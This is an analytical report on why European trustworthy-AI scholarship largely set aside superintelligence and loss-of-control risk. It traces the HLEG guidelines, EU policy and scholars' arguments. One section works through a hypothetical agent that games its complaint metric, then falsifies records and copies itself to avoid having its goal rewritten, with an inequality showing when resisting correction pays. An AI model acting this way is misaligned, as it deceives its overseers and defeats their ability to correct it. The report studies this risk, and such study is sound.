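# Why European trustworthy-AI scholarship long set aside superintelligence and loss-of-control risk

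## What are trustworthy AI, superintelligence and loss of control?

Trustworthy AI is the European Union's term for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. An expert group working for the European Commission defined it in 2019, and the term soon also covered research on algorithmic discrimination, privacy, explaining what a system does, testing and certification. An older body of writing, long mostly British and American, concerns AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time. The central worry in it is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Much of this writing deals with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that exceeds human abilities across almost all domains, and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most intellectual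 tasks.

Between about 2017 and 2023, European research on trustworthy AI had little to do with research on superintelligence and loss of control. Most European scholars of trustworthy AI studied present harms, meaning the damage that deployed systems already do, and left the other two topics to others. "European" here covers the EU and close research partners such as Switzerland and Norway. This report treats Britain separately because research centres in Oxford and Cambridge began studying the extreme risks of AI early.

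### The 2019 definition

In June 2018 the Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) and asked it to write practical ethical guidance for people who build and use AI. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019.

The three-part formula came out of that consultation. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, described the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The draft had only two components. The first was respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles, and the second was technical robustness. Commenters objected that the first conflated law and ethics, and some suspected an attempt to replace binding rules with voluntary ethics.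 A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the group split the first component in two.

"Lawful" means complying with the law that already applies. "Ethical" covers cases where the law lags behind the technology or doesn't fit it. The High-Level Expert Group included "robust" because well-meant systems also cause accidents, and this component has both a social and a technical side. The group considered each component necessary but none sufficient. Its Guidelines are voluntary and develop only the ethical and robust components. In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook entry for computer scientists, Francesca Pratesi and Umberto Straccia explain that the group took compliance with existing law for granted.

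Whether a machine can deserve trust at all was contentious. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a Swiss and German response to the draft, Loi, Gießler and colleagues asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the word applies to the AI or to the people behind it. The HLEG's final text applies it to the whole arrangement of system, developers, operators and users.

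From EU fundamental rights the group derived four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability), and from the principles seven requirements. Following the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they come to this:

- Human agency and oversight: the system helps people to make informed decisions and supports their fundamental rights, and people keep proper means of overseeing it.
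- Technical robustness and safety: it is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: it respects privacy, and its operators look after the quality of the data and control access to them.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand its decisions, know that they are dealing with an AI system, and know its limits.
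- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits all human beings, future generations included, and does not harm the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine it, somebody answers for its results, and the people it harms have a route to redress.

Each requirement came with questions for practitioners to ask about their own systems. Organisations tried the questions out between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the HLEG turned them into ALTAI, a voluntary self-assessment checklist. The EU's AI Act later made conformity assessment, a separate procedure that checks whether a product meets its legal requirements, compulsory for some AI systems.

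### Who the scholars are

The ethicists and lawyers are the most visible group because they supplied much of the field's vocabulary, but they shared the HLEG with business representatives and other academics. Loi and colleagues counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics, 5 people from civil society and 6 others among its members. The academics, who held about a third of the seats, came from ethics, philosophy, law, computer science and engineering. According to Smuha, the HLEG's first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing panel of academics that advises the Commission.

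Computer scientists are far more numerous, and they formed networks at about the same time. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, began on 18 June 2018 with a vision document that 600 senior researchers and other interested parties had signed. It covers all branches of AI and declares a focus on "human-centred" AI. By CLAIRE's own account, its research network has grown to more than 400 groups and institutions in 37 countries, and ten members of the HLEG were among its supporters. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS, concentrates on machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data. Its founders, including Bernhard Schölkopf, Max Welling and Sepp Hochreiter, announced it at a conference in Montreal on 6 December 2018. The founding statement from ELLIS (2018) is mostly about keeping European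 research competitive. ELLIS now lists 41 units in 17 countries and 16 research programmes, whose subjects include human-centric and trustworthy AI.

TAILOR was smaller and closer to the 2019 definition. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden led this EU-funded project on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI from September 2020 to August 2024. It had 55 academic and industrial partners, according to CRIL's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*. The funding came from a call worth 50 million euros, according to *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, published by the German research centre DFKI. Members of CLAIRE coordinated four of the five winning proposals. TAILOR's researchers divided trustworthiness into dimensions that they could study with technical methods. DFKI lists explainability, safety, fairness, responsibility and reproducibility,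 privacy, and sustainability. These dimensions clearly overlap with the HLEG's seven requirements and give a fair picture of how the Commission's formula became a research agenda.

Another group is the engineers who verify, test and certify systems, many of them in or near industry. Their problem predates the Guidelines. Before software can help fly a plane or steer a car, someone has to show that it is safe enough, and the standards for doing so were developed for programs that people write line by line. They are poorly suited to programs that learn their behaviour from data. The literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) found that no certification method for such software yet existed. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper for IRT Saint Exupéry, a research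 institute in Toulouse. The contributors worked at Airbus, its subsidiary Apsys, the car-parts maker Continental and the DGA, the French defence procurement agency.

These groups overlap. Lawyers sat with computer scientists in the HLEG, and CLAIRE has an advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions. But the groups use "safety" differently. A certification engineer means a low enough rate of dangerous failure in a known use, while a lawyer means something closer to the protection of a person from harm. Neither meaning automatically includes the possibility that a system works against the people who try to correct it.

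### The loss-of-control argument

Suppose a company puts a software agent in charge of customer complaints and gives it the goal of keeping the number of open complaints low. The managers want satisfied customers and use the number as a stand-in. The agent finds that it can close complaints without solving them. The managers notice and decide to rewrite the goal, which will make the number of open complaints go up. So, of the plans the agent can work out, the ones in which the rewrite never happens score best on its current goal. It might falsify the records that the managers read, or keep a copy of itself running on another machine.

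In its simplest form, the argument is that a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would hinder that goal. "Reason" here means that resistance scores higher than compliance on the measure the system uses to select its actions. It does not imply that the system has feelings, malice or a wish to live. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument widely known with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

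A little algebra shows how strong the reason is. Let U be how well the system's goal turns out if people leave it alone, and V how well it turns out after a correction. Let p be the chance that people attempt a correction, q the chance that resistance defeats the attempt, and c the cost of resisting, measured on the same scale. By the system's own measure, resistance then pays when

p × q × (U − V) > c.

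If, for illustration, p = 0.5, U − V = 100 and c = 8, a clumsy system with q = 0.1 would gain 5 by resisting and lose 8, so it would do better to comply. A more able system with q = 0.9, with the same bad goal and the same managers, would gain 45 and lose 8, so it would do better to resist. An operator who had watched only the clumsy system would have seen good behaviour throughout and learned little about the able one.

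Superintelligence makes this worse because it raises q and lowers c. It also weakens the remedies. People have trouble checking work they can't follow, so they notice a bad goal later or never, and a stronger system is more likely to find any remaining gap between the goal as written and the goal as meant. Engineers usually get a design right by letting early versions fail and fixing them, but that method requires that they can still switch the system off after its first serious failure.

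The definition of loss of control does not require superintelligence. The value of q depends on both the overseers and the machine, and it can be high even for a mediocre system that acts fast, runs in many copies, or works unmonitored. Ordinary software has already escaped its maker's control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program with essentially no intelligence. It spread through the early internet much faster than he had planned, and he could not call it back. People can also lose control without any resistance from the system, by depending on it so heavily that a hospital or a power grid could not run for a day without it.

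The argument assumes a system that plans ahead towards a fairly stable goal, can foresee being corrected, and has a goal that gives no weight to accepting correction. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute. The argument does not address whether or when anyone will build such a system.

Two of the seven requirements come close to addressing this problem. In the Guidelines, human oversight can mean that a person can intervene in every decision (human-in-the-loop), monitors the system and steps in when necessary (human-on-the-loop), or decides whether and how to use the system at all (human-in-command). The robustness requirement adds a fallback plan. These measures all help against a system that fails by accident. If a system has a reason to resist, they help only as long as the intervention works, which is uncertain.

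### Events from 2017 to 2026

- January 2017: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the Asilomar AI Principles, which include a principle on superintelligence.
- February 2017: the European Parliament asks the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics.
- April 2018: the Commission presents its AI strategy.
- June 2018: the HLEG meets for the first time, and CLAIRE begins.
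- December 2018: researchers found ELLIS, and the HLEG publishes its draft.
- April 2019: the HLEG presents the final Guidelines.
- February 2020: the Commission publishes a white paper on AI.
- September 2020: TAILOR starts work.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- November 2022: the American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the pause letter asks for a six-month halt to training the largest AI models.
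- May 2023: the extinction-risk statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- July 2025: the Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks.
- August 2026: under the Act's timetable, the Commission gains the power to fine providers of such models.

### What "set aside" means

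Setting a risk aside means knowing about it and leaving it out of one's work, whether the reason is good, bad or unrecorded. A scholar may also be silent about a risk because she has never heard of it, or because she has examined the argument for it and shown where it fails, but neither counts as setting it aside.

The HLEG certainly knew about concerns over superintelligence and loss of control. One of its 52 members was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and two of the centre's researchers contributed advice. Smuha reports that members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the Guidelines. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) quotes Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complaining afterwards that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

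The group didn't refute the loss-of-control argument either. According to Smuha, its members widely accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment but disagreed about whether AGI was one of them. Loi and colleagues criticised the draft's section on longer-term concerns for giving no scientific basis for its claims. It is reasonable to expect evidence in a public document, but their criticism doesn't show that the loss-of-control argument is wrong.

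A conclusion about a committee of 52 may not apply to the thousands of researchers in CLAIRE or ELLIS, and membership figures don't show what any of them had read. The term "set aside" fits the certification engineers least well. An engineer who has to show that one aircraft component fails rarely enough can do the whole job without encountering the question of superintelligence, so they can leave it out without deciding to.

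## How far did European scholars set these risks aside?

European scholars largely set these risks aside, though less completely than some critics claimed at the time. The HLEG wrote a section on self-improving AI into its draft guidelines, then reduced it to a paragraph and a footnote. The Commission had already declined to discuss "speculative" questions, and the German government built its AI strategy around systems that solve specific problems. A few European researchers did write about superintelligence and loss of control throughout the period, and several of them worked together. The evidence is much better for official documents, some of which scholars helped to write, than for research.

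### What the HLEG drafted and what it kept

In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft that listed five "critical concerns" in section 5: the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and, in section 5.5, "potential longer-term concerns". The members admitted that they had not agreed how serious any of these were. They added a separate notice to section 5.5, calling it "highly controversial", and asked the public for comments.

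Section 5.5 begins by observing that all current AI works only in particular domains and needs trained people to specify its targets. It then gives three examples of what might come later:

- Artificial consciousness: AI systems that have subjective experience, and so might suffer.
- Artificial moral agents: systems that reach moral judgments by themselves and act on them.
- Recursively self-improving AGI: a system that develops a more powerful successor, which can do the same again, with nobody supervising the process.

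The HLEG thought all three belonged to the very distant future. It wrote that their probability "may from today's perspective be very low", but that the harm could in some cases be very high.

The HLEG explains its worry about self-improving AGI in a footnote. Designers might carefully build human values into the original system and still have no assurance that those values would survive repeated redesign. The usual loss-of-control argument is about a system that keeps a bad goal and resists attempts to change it, whereas the HLEG worries that a good goal could drift. Making a system's goal more stable protects against drift but makes resistance to correction worse.

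The group therefore recommended keeping such risks in view and spending resources on reducing the uncertainty about them. The reasoning resembles insurance. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance that would do 10,000 times the damage of an ordinary failure weighs as much as ten ordinary failures (0.001 × 10,000 = 10). But the group also mentioned "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that science can't compute their probability. Without that probability, the calculation can't be done, and there are no good grounds for calling the probability very low. Loi and colleagues had a point when they complained that the section lacked a scientific basis, but it's still a reasonable argument for doing research, which is what the HLEG asked for.

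The final text of April 2019 contains much less about this concern. Hedlund (2022) compared the versions in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, a study of the main EU documents on AI, and found that the group had toned the concern down.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pages 12–13, in the chapter on rights and principles | Page 35, near the end |
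| Examples | Three, in the main text, with a footnote explaining each | AGI and superintelligence among others, in a footnote |
| Status of the concerns | Speculative, perhaps very improbable, possibly very harmful | Concerns that can be "hypothesized" |
| Response | Keep them "into consideration" and invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Keep them "into consideration" and reassess them regularly |
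| Disagreement | A notice that the members had not agreed | "Some" think AGI and the rest "can be examples"; "many others" think them unrealistic |

The most important cut was probably the footnote on how a self-improving system could drift away from human values. Someone who read only the final Guidelines would learn that some people worry about AGI, but not why. The Guidelines also dropped the call to invest in research on the uncertainty. The balance of opinion was described differently too. In December the members recorded that they disagreed, while the new footnote in April contrasted "some" with "many others" without giving a count.

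Two contemporary accounts overstate the change. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote, but a short passage also remained in the main text. Thomas Metzinger, the German philosopher in the group, complained in a newspaper article that the Guidelines ignored long-term risks. In extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". This passage is vague, but the Guidelines did not quite ignore the risks, since they recommend keeping the concerns under consideration. The HLEG clearly did set the risk aside, because it mentioned it but left it out of the seven requirements on which it expected developers to act.

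### Who wanted the passage out

According to Klöver and Fanta, two members "had threatened to withdraw" if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. They were Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, and Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher then at Oxford. The journalists had interviewed Metzinger and other members of the group but named no source for this claim. It deserves some caution, because it may have come from someone on the other side of the argument. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't establish that the threat decided the matter. According to Smuha, many members argued about AGI until the end of the last meeting.

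Metzinger blamed industry for weakening the Guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta give details that support him on one issue. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document, and it did. But the only people the journalists name as objecting to the long-term section are academics, so business influence may not explain both deletions.

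The two sides were closer than the threat suggests. Metzinger conceded to the journalists that systems with their own consciousness or morality were very unlikely, but argued that such risks still should not be ignored. His opponents considered them unrealistic, in the words of the final footnote. They disagreed largely about whether a practical guide should cover a very unlikely catastrophe, and one can decide that it shouldn't without refuting the arguments that the risk exists.

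Some people pushed for more attention to these risks. Avin and Belfield sent advice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group*, while the draft Guidelines were open for comment from 18 December to 1 February. The Swedish mathematician Häggström published comments on the draft in January. Towards the end of the process, he worked with Metzinger on new text for the Guidelines, but he reports that none of it reached the final version.

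### Parliament, Commission and member states

The most dramatic official language on superintelligence predates the HLEG. It comes from the drafting of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the Commission for legislation on robots. An early draft contained a recital, one of the numbered reasons at the start of such a text, on AI that surpasses human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". The drafters warned that such AI could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation if people did not prepare for it. The version in the European Parliament's draft adds that humanity's say over its own future, and even its survival, might be at stake.

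CNNMoney (2016) quoted the passage that June, in an article mainly about how robots might have to pay taxes. That focus isn't surprising, since a parliament could act on taxes. A recital in a draft isn't a position that the Parliament took, but it shows that the people drafting EU policy had come across the loss-of-control argument by 2016, two years before the HLEG existed.

In its 2017 reply to the Parliament, which Hedlund quotes, the Commission rejected issues of a "speculative" nature and wanted to "address concrete problems we are facing today". At a workshop the Commission organised in 2018, several member states asked to discuss realistic scenarios because they felt that debates about dystopian applications, such as killer robots, were getting in the way of beneficial AI. Their objection covered more than superintelligence, since autonomous weapons were already under development and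 the HLEG discussed them separately from its long-term concerns.

Hedlund concludes that AGI "never really was an issue" in the EU process and that it was "gradually phased out". The first claim is a little too strong, given the Parliament's draft, and the second suggests a smoother decline than the one that occurred. The Commission refused to take up the topic in 2017, the HLEG brought it back in December 2018, and four months later the HLEG had reduced it to a marginal point. After that, it did disappear from the Commission's main texts. The 2020 white paper tied high-risk AI to safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights. The Commission tailored its 2021 proposal for the AI Act to concerns that can "reasonably be anticipated in the near future".

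The Commission also called the proposal's definition of AI "future-proof", meaning it should cope with fast technical and commercial change. Hedlund finds the absence of AGI odd in a law with that ambition. She argues that even a tiny probability of AGI would have justified considering it if the stakes are as high as Bostrom and others maintain. One defence of the Commission is that a flexible law can deal with a new kind of system when one appears, but this assumes there will be time to amend the law before the system does serious harm, which people worried about superintelligence doubt.

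Germany's AI strategy of November 2018 is unusually explicit among national texts in distinguishing "strong" AI, which matches or exceeds human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems. The federal government based its policy on weak AI. A 2019 briefing from the European Parliament's research service made a similar division, explaining the techniques in use and treating more general systems separately, as speculative. Both distinctions were reasonable, since no system at the time came close to human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, and a briefing that blurred the difference would have misled its readers. But separating present AI from speculative AI also made it easy to devote all the work to present systems.

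These documents show what governments wanted to hear about, but not how thousands of researchers spent their time. The best quantitative evidence on that is also incomplete.

### How separate were ethics and safety research?

The largest count comes from the United States. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check whether each paper belonged. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

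Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as safety if it matched only safety terms (2,874 papers) and as ethics if it matched only ethics terms (2,959). The remaining 609 matched both. They classified authors in the same way, by adding up their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. If researchers had picked partners at random from two groups of these sizes, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a group, so chance does not explain the divide.

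The 83.1 per cent figure also seems to describe only the less mixed half of the community. The three percentages fit together exactly if one leaves out every collaboration involving a "mixed" author, whose papers matched both safety and ethics terms. For each collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author, there are then about 2.8 between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83 per cent, are within one field. Mixed authors made up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51 per cent. But a single matching term was enough to make an author mixed, so that share probably exaggerates how many people took a serious interest in both subjects.

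Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely authors in the two fields were linked through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when they randomly shuffled the field labels and left the network unchanged. They also stress that links between the fields depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the co-authorship network rather than anything specific to ethics or safety.

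This is only indirect evidence about Europe, because the study covers researchers from elsewhere too and its headline figures don't separate out European authors. It also leaves out journals, where European lawyers and philosophers publish much of their work, and includes more than two years after the pause letter. Its "safety" category is broader than loss of control. It includes robustness to unfamiliar data, which European engineers studied under the name of trustworthy AI, so a European researcher could fall on the safety side of the network without ever having written about superintelligence.

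The figures make it plausible that European ethicists had few colleagues who worked on loss of control, but they don't measure how many European papers discussed it. The research agendas are a better guide to that. TAILOR's dimensions of trustworthiness, from explainability to sustainability, include "safety" but no separate entry for AGI or loss of control.

### The exceptions

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, is the clearest exception in the EU. His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) deals with the dangers of several emerging technologies, including AI. In autumn 2017 GoCAS, a centre for advanced studies belonging to Gothenburg's two universities, hosted a two-month programme for visiting researchers on existential risk, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Häggström recalls that the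 visitors talked a good deal about suffering, including whether a future in which people settle other galaxies and fill them with severe suffering would be worse than human extinction.

Metzinger came to the subject from the philosophy of mind and held a chair at the University of Mainz, a public university. His writing on AI is distinctive for its concern for machines as well as people. He wanted legislation against a range of risks, from autonomous weapons to building machines that can suffer. A footnote on artificial consciousness in the draft Guidelines also warns of "large amounts of suffering". He and Häggström both contributed to the Parliament's 2018 essay collection on whether to fear AI.

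Metzinger also co-wrote a 2015 policy paper on the opportunities and risks of AI, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German-Swiss charity funded by donations. The foundation was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The paper discussed superintelligence alongside nearer problems such as automation. It appeared two years before the Asilomar Principles and three years before the HLEG began work, so an argument for taking the risk from superintelligence seriously was available in German-speaking Europe from the start of the period.

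The same few people appear repeatedly in these sources, which makes the exceptions look more numerous than they were. Metzinger had a part in the 2015 paper, the Parliament's collection and the HLEG's draft, and Häggström in the collection and the unsuccessful attempt to add text to the Guidelines. Two professors are few compared with the hundreds of research groups in CLAIRE, though others may well have published less visibly.

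These risks received much more attention in Britain. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and, from 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studied both present and long-term questions. Private money was important to all three. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave the newer Cambridge centre £10 million, and the Oxford institute received large grants from Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a particular interest in catastrophic risks.

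The claim that Europe set these risks aside depends partly on whether Britain is counted, since it was a member of the EU until January 2020. If it is, Europe was home to some of the world's best-known research on superintelligence for most of the period.

A workshop series called SafeAI brought some of these groups together. The organisers included Huáscar Espinoza of the CEA, a French public research organisation, José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge existential-risk centre. They invited work on safety engineering, the discipline used to certify aircraft and cars, and on the longer-term behaviour of more general systems. The first workshop took place in Honolulu in January 2019, while the HLEG was still collecting comments on section 5.5.

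## Did they think superintelligence was implausible?

Many thought superintelligence was implausible, and some said so publicly. The HLEG's final footnote records that many members thought AGI and superintelligence were unrealistic. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) told members of the European Parliament that self-replicating robots might have extreme effects "centuries from now" but were unlikely.

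People gave their reasons much less often. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, set out his for the Parliament in 2018. Luciano Floridi had given his in 2016, two years before he joined the HLEG. Both worked in Britain, so disbelief was not limited to the continent. The most technical argument came from the Dutch cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues in 2024. It came too late to influence what anyone studied before the pause letter, but it is a precise version of a doubt that Bentley had expressed loosely.

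### Bentley: each problem needs its own algorithm

At a workshop the Parliament held in October 2017, Bentley argued that AI is good at specific tasks but will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017, *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*). The four panellists then wrote up their positions for a collection of essays, published in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). Bentley's essay rests on three "laws of AI", which he offers as a summary of decades of research.

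One of Bentley's laws is that intelligence grows only under pressure. A police system that reads number plates would never get cleverer, even if it could modify itself, because its job requires nothing more. Bentley concludes that no AI will improve beyond its makers' control, since they have to keep setting it harder problems. He is right that improvement needs pressure, but people don't always have to supply it. In 2017 the London company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. However, board games have clear winners, which most real-world tasks lack.

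Another law is that intelligence requires the right structure, which more computing power can't replace. Bentley relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no algorithm beats all others on all problems. Suppose a program has seen the labels of two objects, each "yes" or "no", and must guess the label of a third. If every combination of labels is equally likely, either guess is right half the time, so no method of guessing is better than another. Bentley infers that every new kind of problem needs a new algorithm.

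But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and the real world contains only some of them, with many regularities in common. The theorem also applies to brains, and Häggström's essay in the same collection uses the human brain as its main counterexample, because it runs something like software that can tackle an open-ended range of problems. Bentley would answer that a brain combines many specialised structures and that nobody knows how to build one. That is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't support "never", and Häggström thought it dogmatic to be certain that no scientist would find such an algorithm in the next century.

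The remaining law concerns testing. Any change to a complex system can break what already works, so developers must retest everything, and the number of cases grows very quickly. An object with 100 features, each with ten possible values, can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. But engineers don't need to test every case. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, however many cases exist (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works only when the tests resemble real use, and it provides little evidence about very rare disasters. Bentley therefore has a point that it is hard to show that a capable system is safe, but this difficulty slows down only developers who insist on testing. The loss-of-control worry is about a system that is capable and insufficiently tested, and his argument makes such a system look more likely.

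Bentley also doubted that a superintelligence would want to hurt anyone. He argued that people would shape it to their needs, as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets, and that cats and dogs aren't plotting to kill us. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who gave the workshop's main lecture, thought people could avoid a machine that would do anything to survive by not building such a stupid system. Häggström replied that nobody has to give a machine the goal of survival, because almost any other goal gives it a reason to keep running. Bentley's comparison with pets also leaves out the fact that breeders were always more capable than the animals they bred.

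Three years later, *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (Häggström, 2021) challenged the popular argument that AGI is far off because AI lacks common sense. That argument cites absurd mistakes, such as a camera system that followed a linesman's bald head instead of the football. Häggström objected that "common sense" tends to mean whatever people still do better than AI. AI will lack it by definition until AGI arrives, so the lack can't show that AGI is far off. He also doubted that AGI was the right threshold, because a system might be able to take control from people while still failing at things a child can do. One AI system had become superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, apparently without learning that a box in a corner is stuck, which every human player soon notices.

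Bentley had at least one sympathetic reader in the Parliament: María Teresa Giménez Barbat, the Spanish member who had asked for the workshop. In her preface to the collection, she warned against legislating on problems that don't exist and described the fear of a hostile superintelligence as exaggerated.

### Floridi: machines act without understanding

Floridi makes a philosophical argument in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Aeon. Computers, he argues, manipulate symbols according to rules, so they handle syntax, the form of the symbols, but have no access to semantics, what the symbols mean. He adds that every computer is a version of the Turing machine, the abstract model that defines what can be computed, so a faster computer has the same limits as a slow one.

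He then explains that machines succeed anyway because people "envelop" them, adapting the surroundings to what a simple machine can manage. For example, people build a dishwasher, a box in which a mindless device works well, rather than a robot that stands at the sink and washes up by hand. Floridi concludes that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible". When people warn that a superintelligence "could" emerge, he thinks the word means only that the idea involves no contradiction, which is no evidence that one will emerge.

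These claims about understanding could all be true and the risk would remain, because the loss-of-control argument only requires a system that selects effective actions. A chess program can win without any concept of what a king is. Similarly, a system might act in ways that stop people from using its off switch without understanding what the switch means. Floridi himself later described large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as agency without intelligence, and the loss-of-control argument depends on agency.

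His point about envelopment is harder to answer. If machines work well only in surroundings that people have prepared for them, a runaway system would soon reach the limits of those surroundings. But people have already prepared much of the world for machines. Banks, power grids, offices and armies run on software and written messages, which suit a machine that only handles symbols.

The limits of Turing machines don't rule out superintelligence either. Häggström argues that the brain is a physical object, that evolution is unlikely to have produced the most intelligent arrangement of matter possible, and that a computer could in principle simulate a better one. Rejecting this argument means denying that physical processes explain intelligence, as the Finnish scholars Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) openly do in *Talking existential risk into being*. They accuse people who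 think physical processes do explain it of a "mereological fallacy", explaining a whole only by the workings of its parts, and ask whether anyone could explain the 2008 financial crisis in terms of particles. In their view, it is people, not brains, who see and think, and intelligence depends on meaning, a body and a life among other people.

Westerstrand and colleagues reject a definition of intelligence as doing the right thing in the circumstances, because it invites people to see minds in devices such as thermostats. They may be right about the word, but a system can have large effects whether or not we call it intelligent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading by programs that had no understanding of money helped to make American stock prices collapse and recover within minutes. Westerstrand and colleagues also acknowledge that research on intelligence and consciousness continues, so their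 critique is a better reason to doubt that AGI is possible than to believe that it's impossible.

### Van Rooij: human-like cognition is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, of Radboud University in Nijmegen, and her colleagues accept that human cognition might be a form of computation, but they deny that anyone could create it by machine learning within a feasible time. They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person does in it.

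For each situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would count as human-like. Someone who picks a behaviour at random succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may be small but must not shrink too fast as n grows. This is a weak requirement. If only two behaviours are possible and one is human-like, chance gives 50 per cent, and a steady 51 per cent would be enough.

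Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for the engineer's task, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, would also solve another problem. In that problem, either some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. This is known to be at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but often seem hard to find. So no fast method for the engineer's task exists unless fast randomised algorithms can solve everything in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the running time instead doubles with each extra symbol, a description of 300 symbols takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

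The proof may be mathematically sound and still not apply to people, as Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof covers learning methods that must cope with any data source from a very broad class, including the hardest to learn. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for each learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others.

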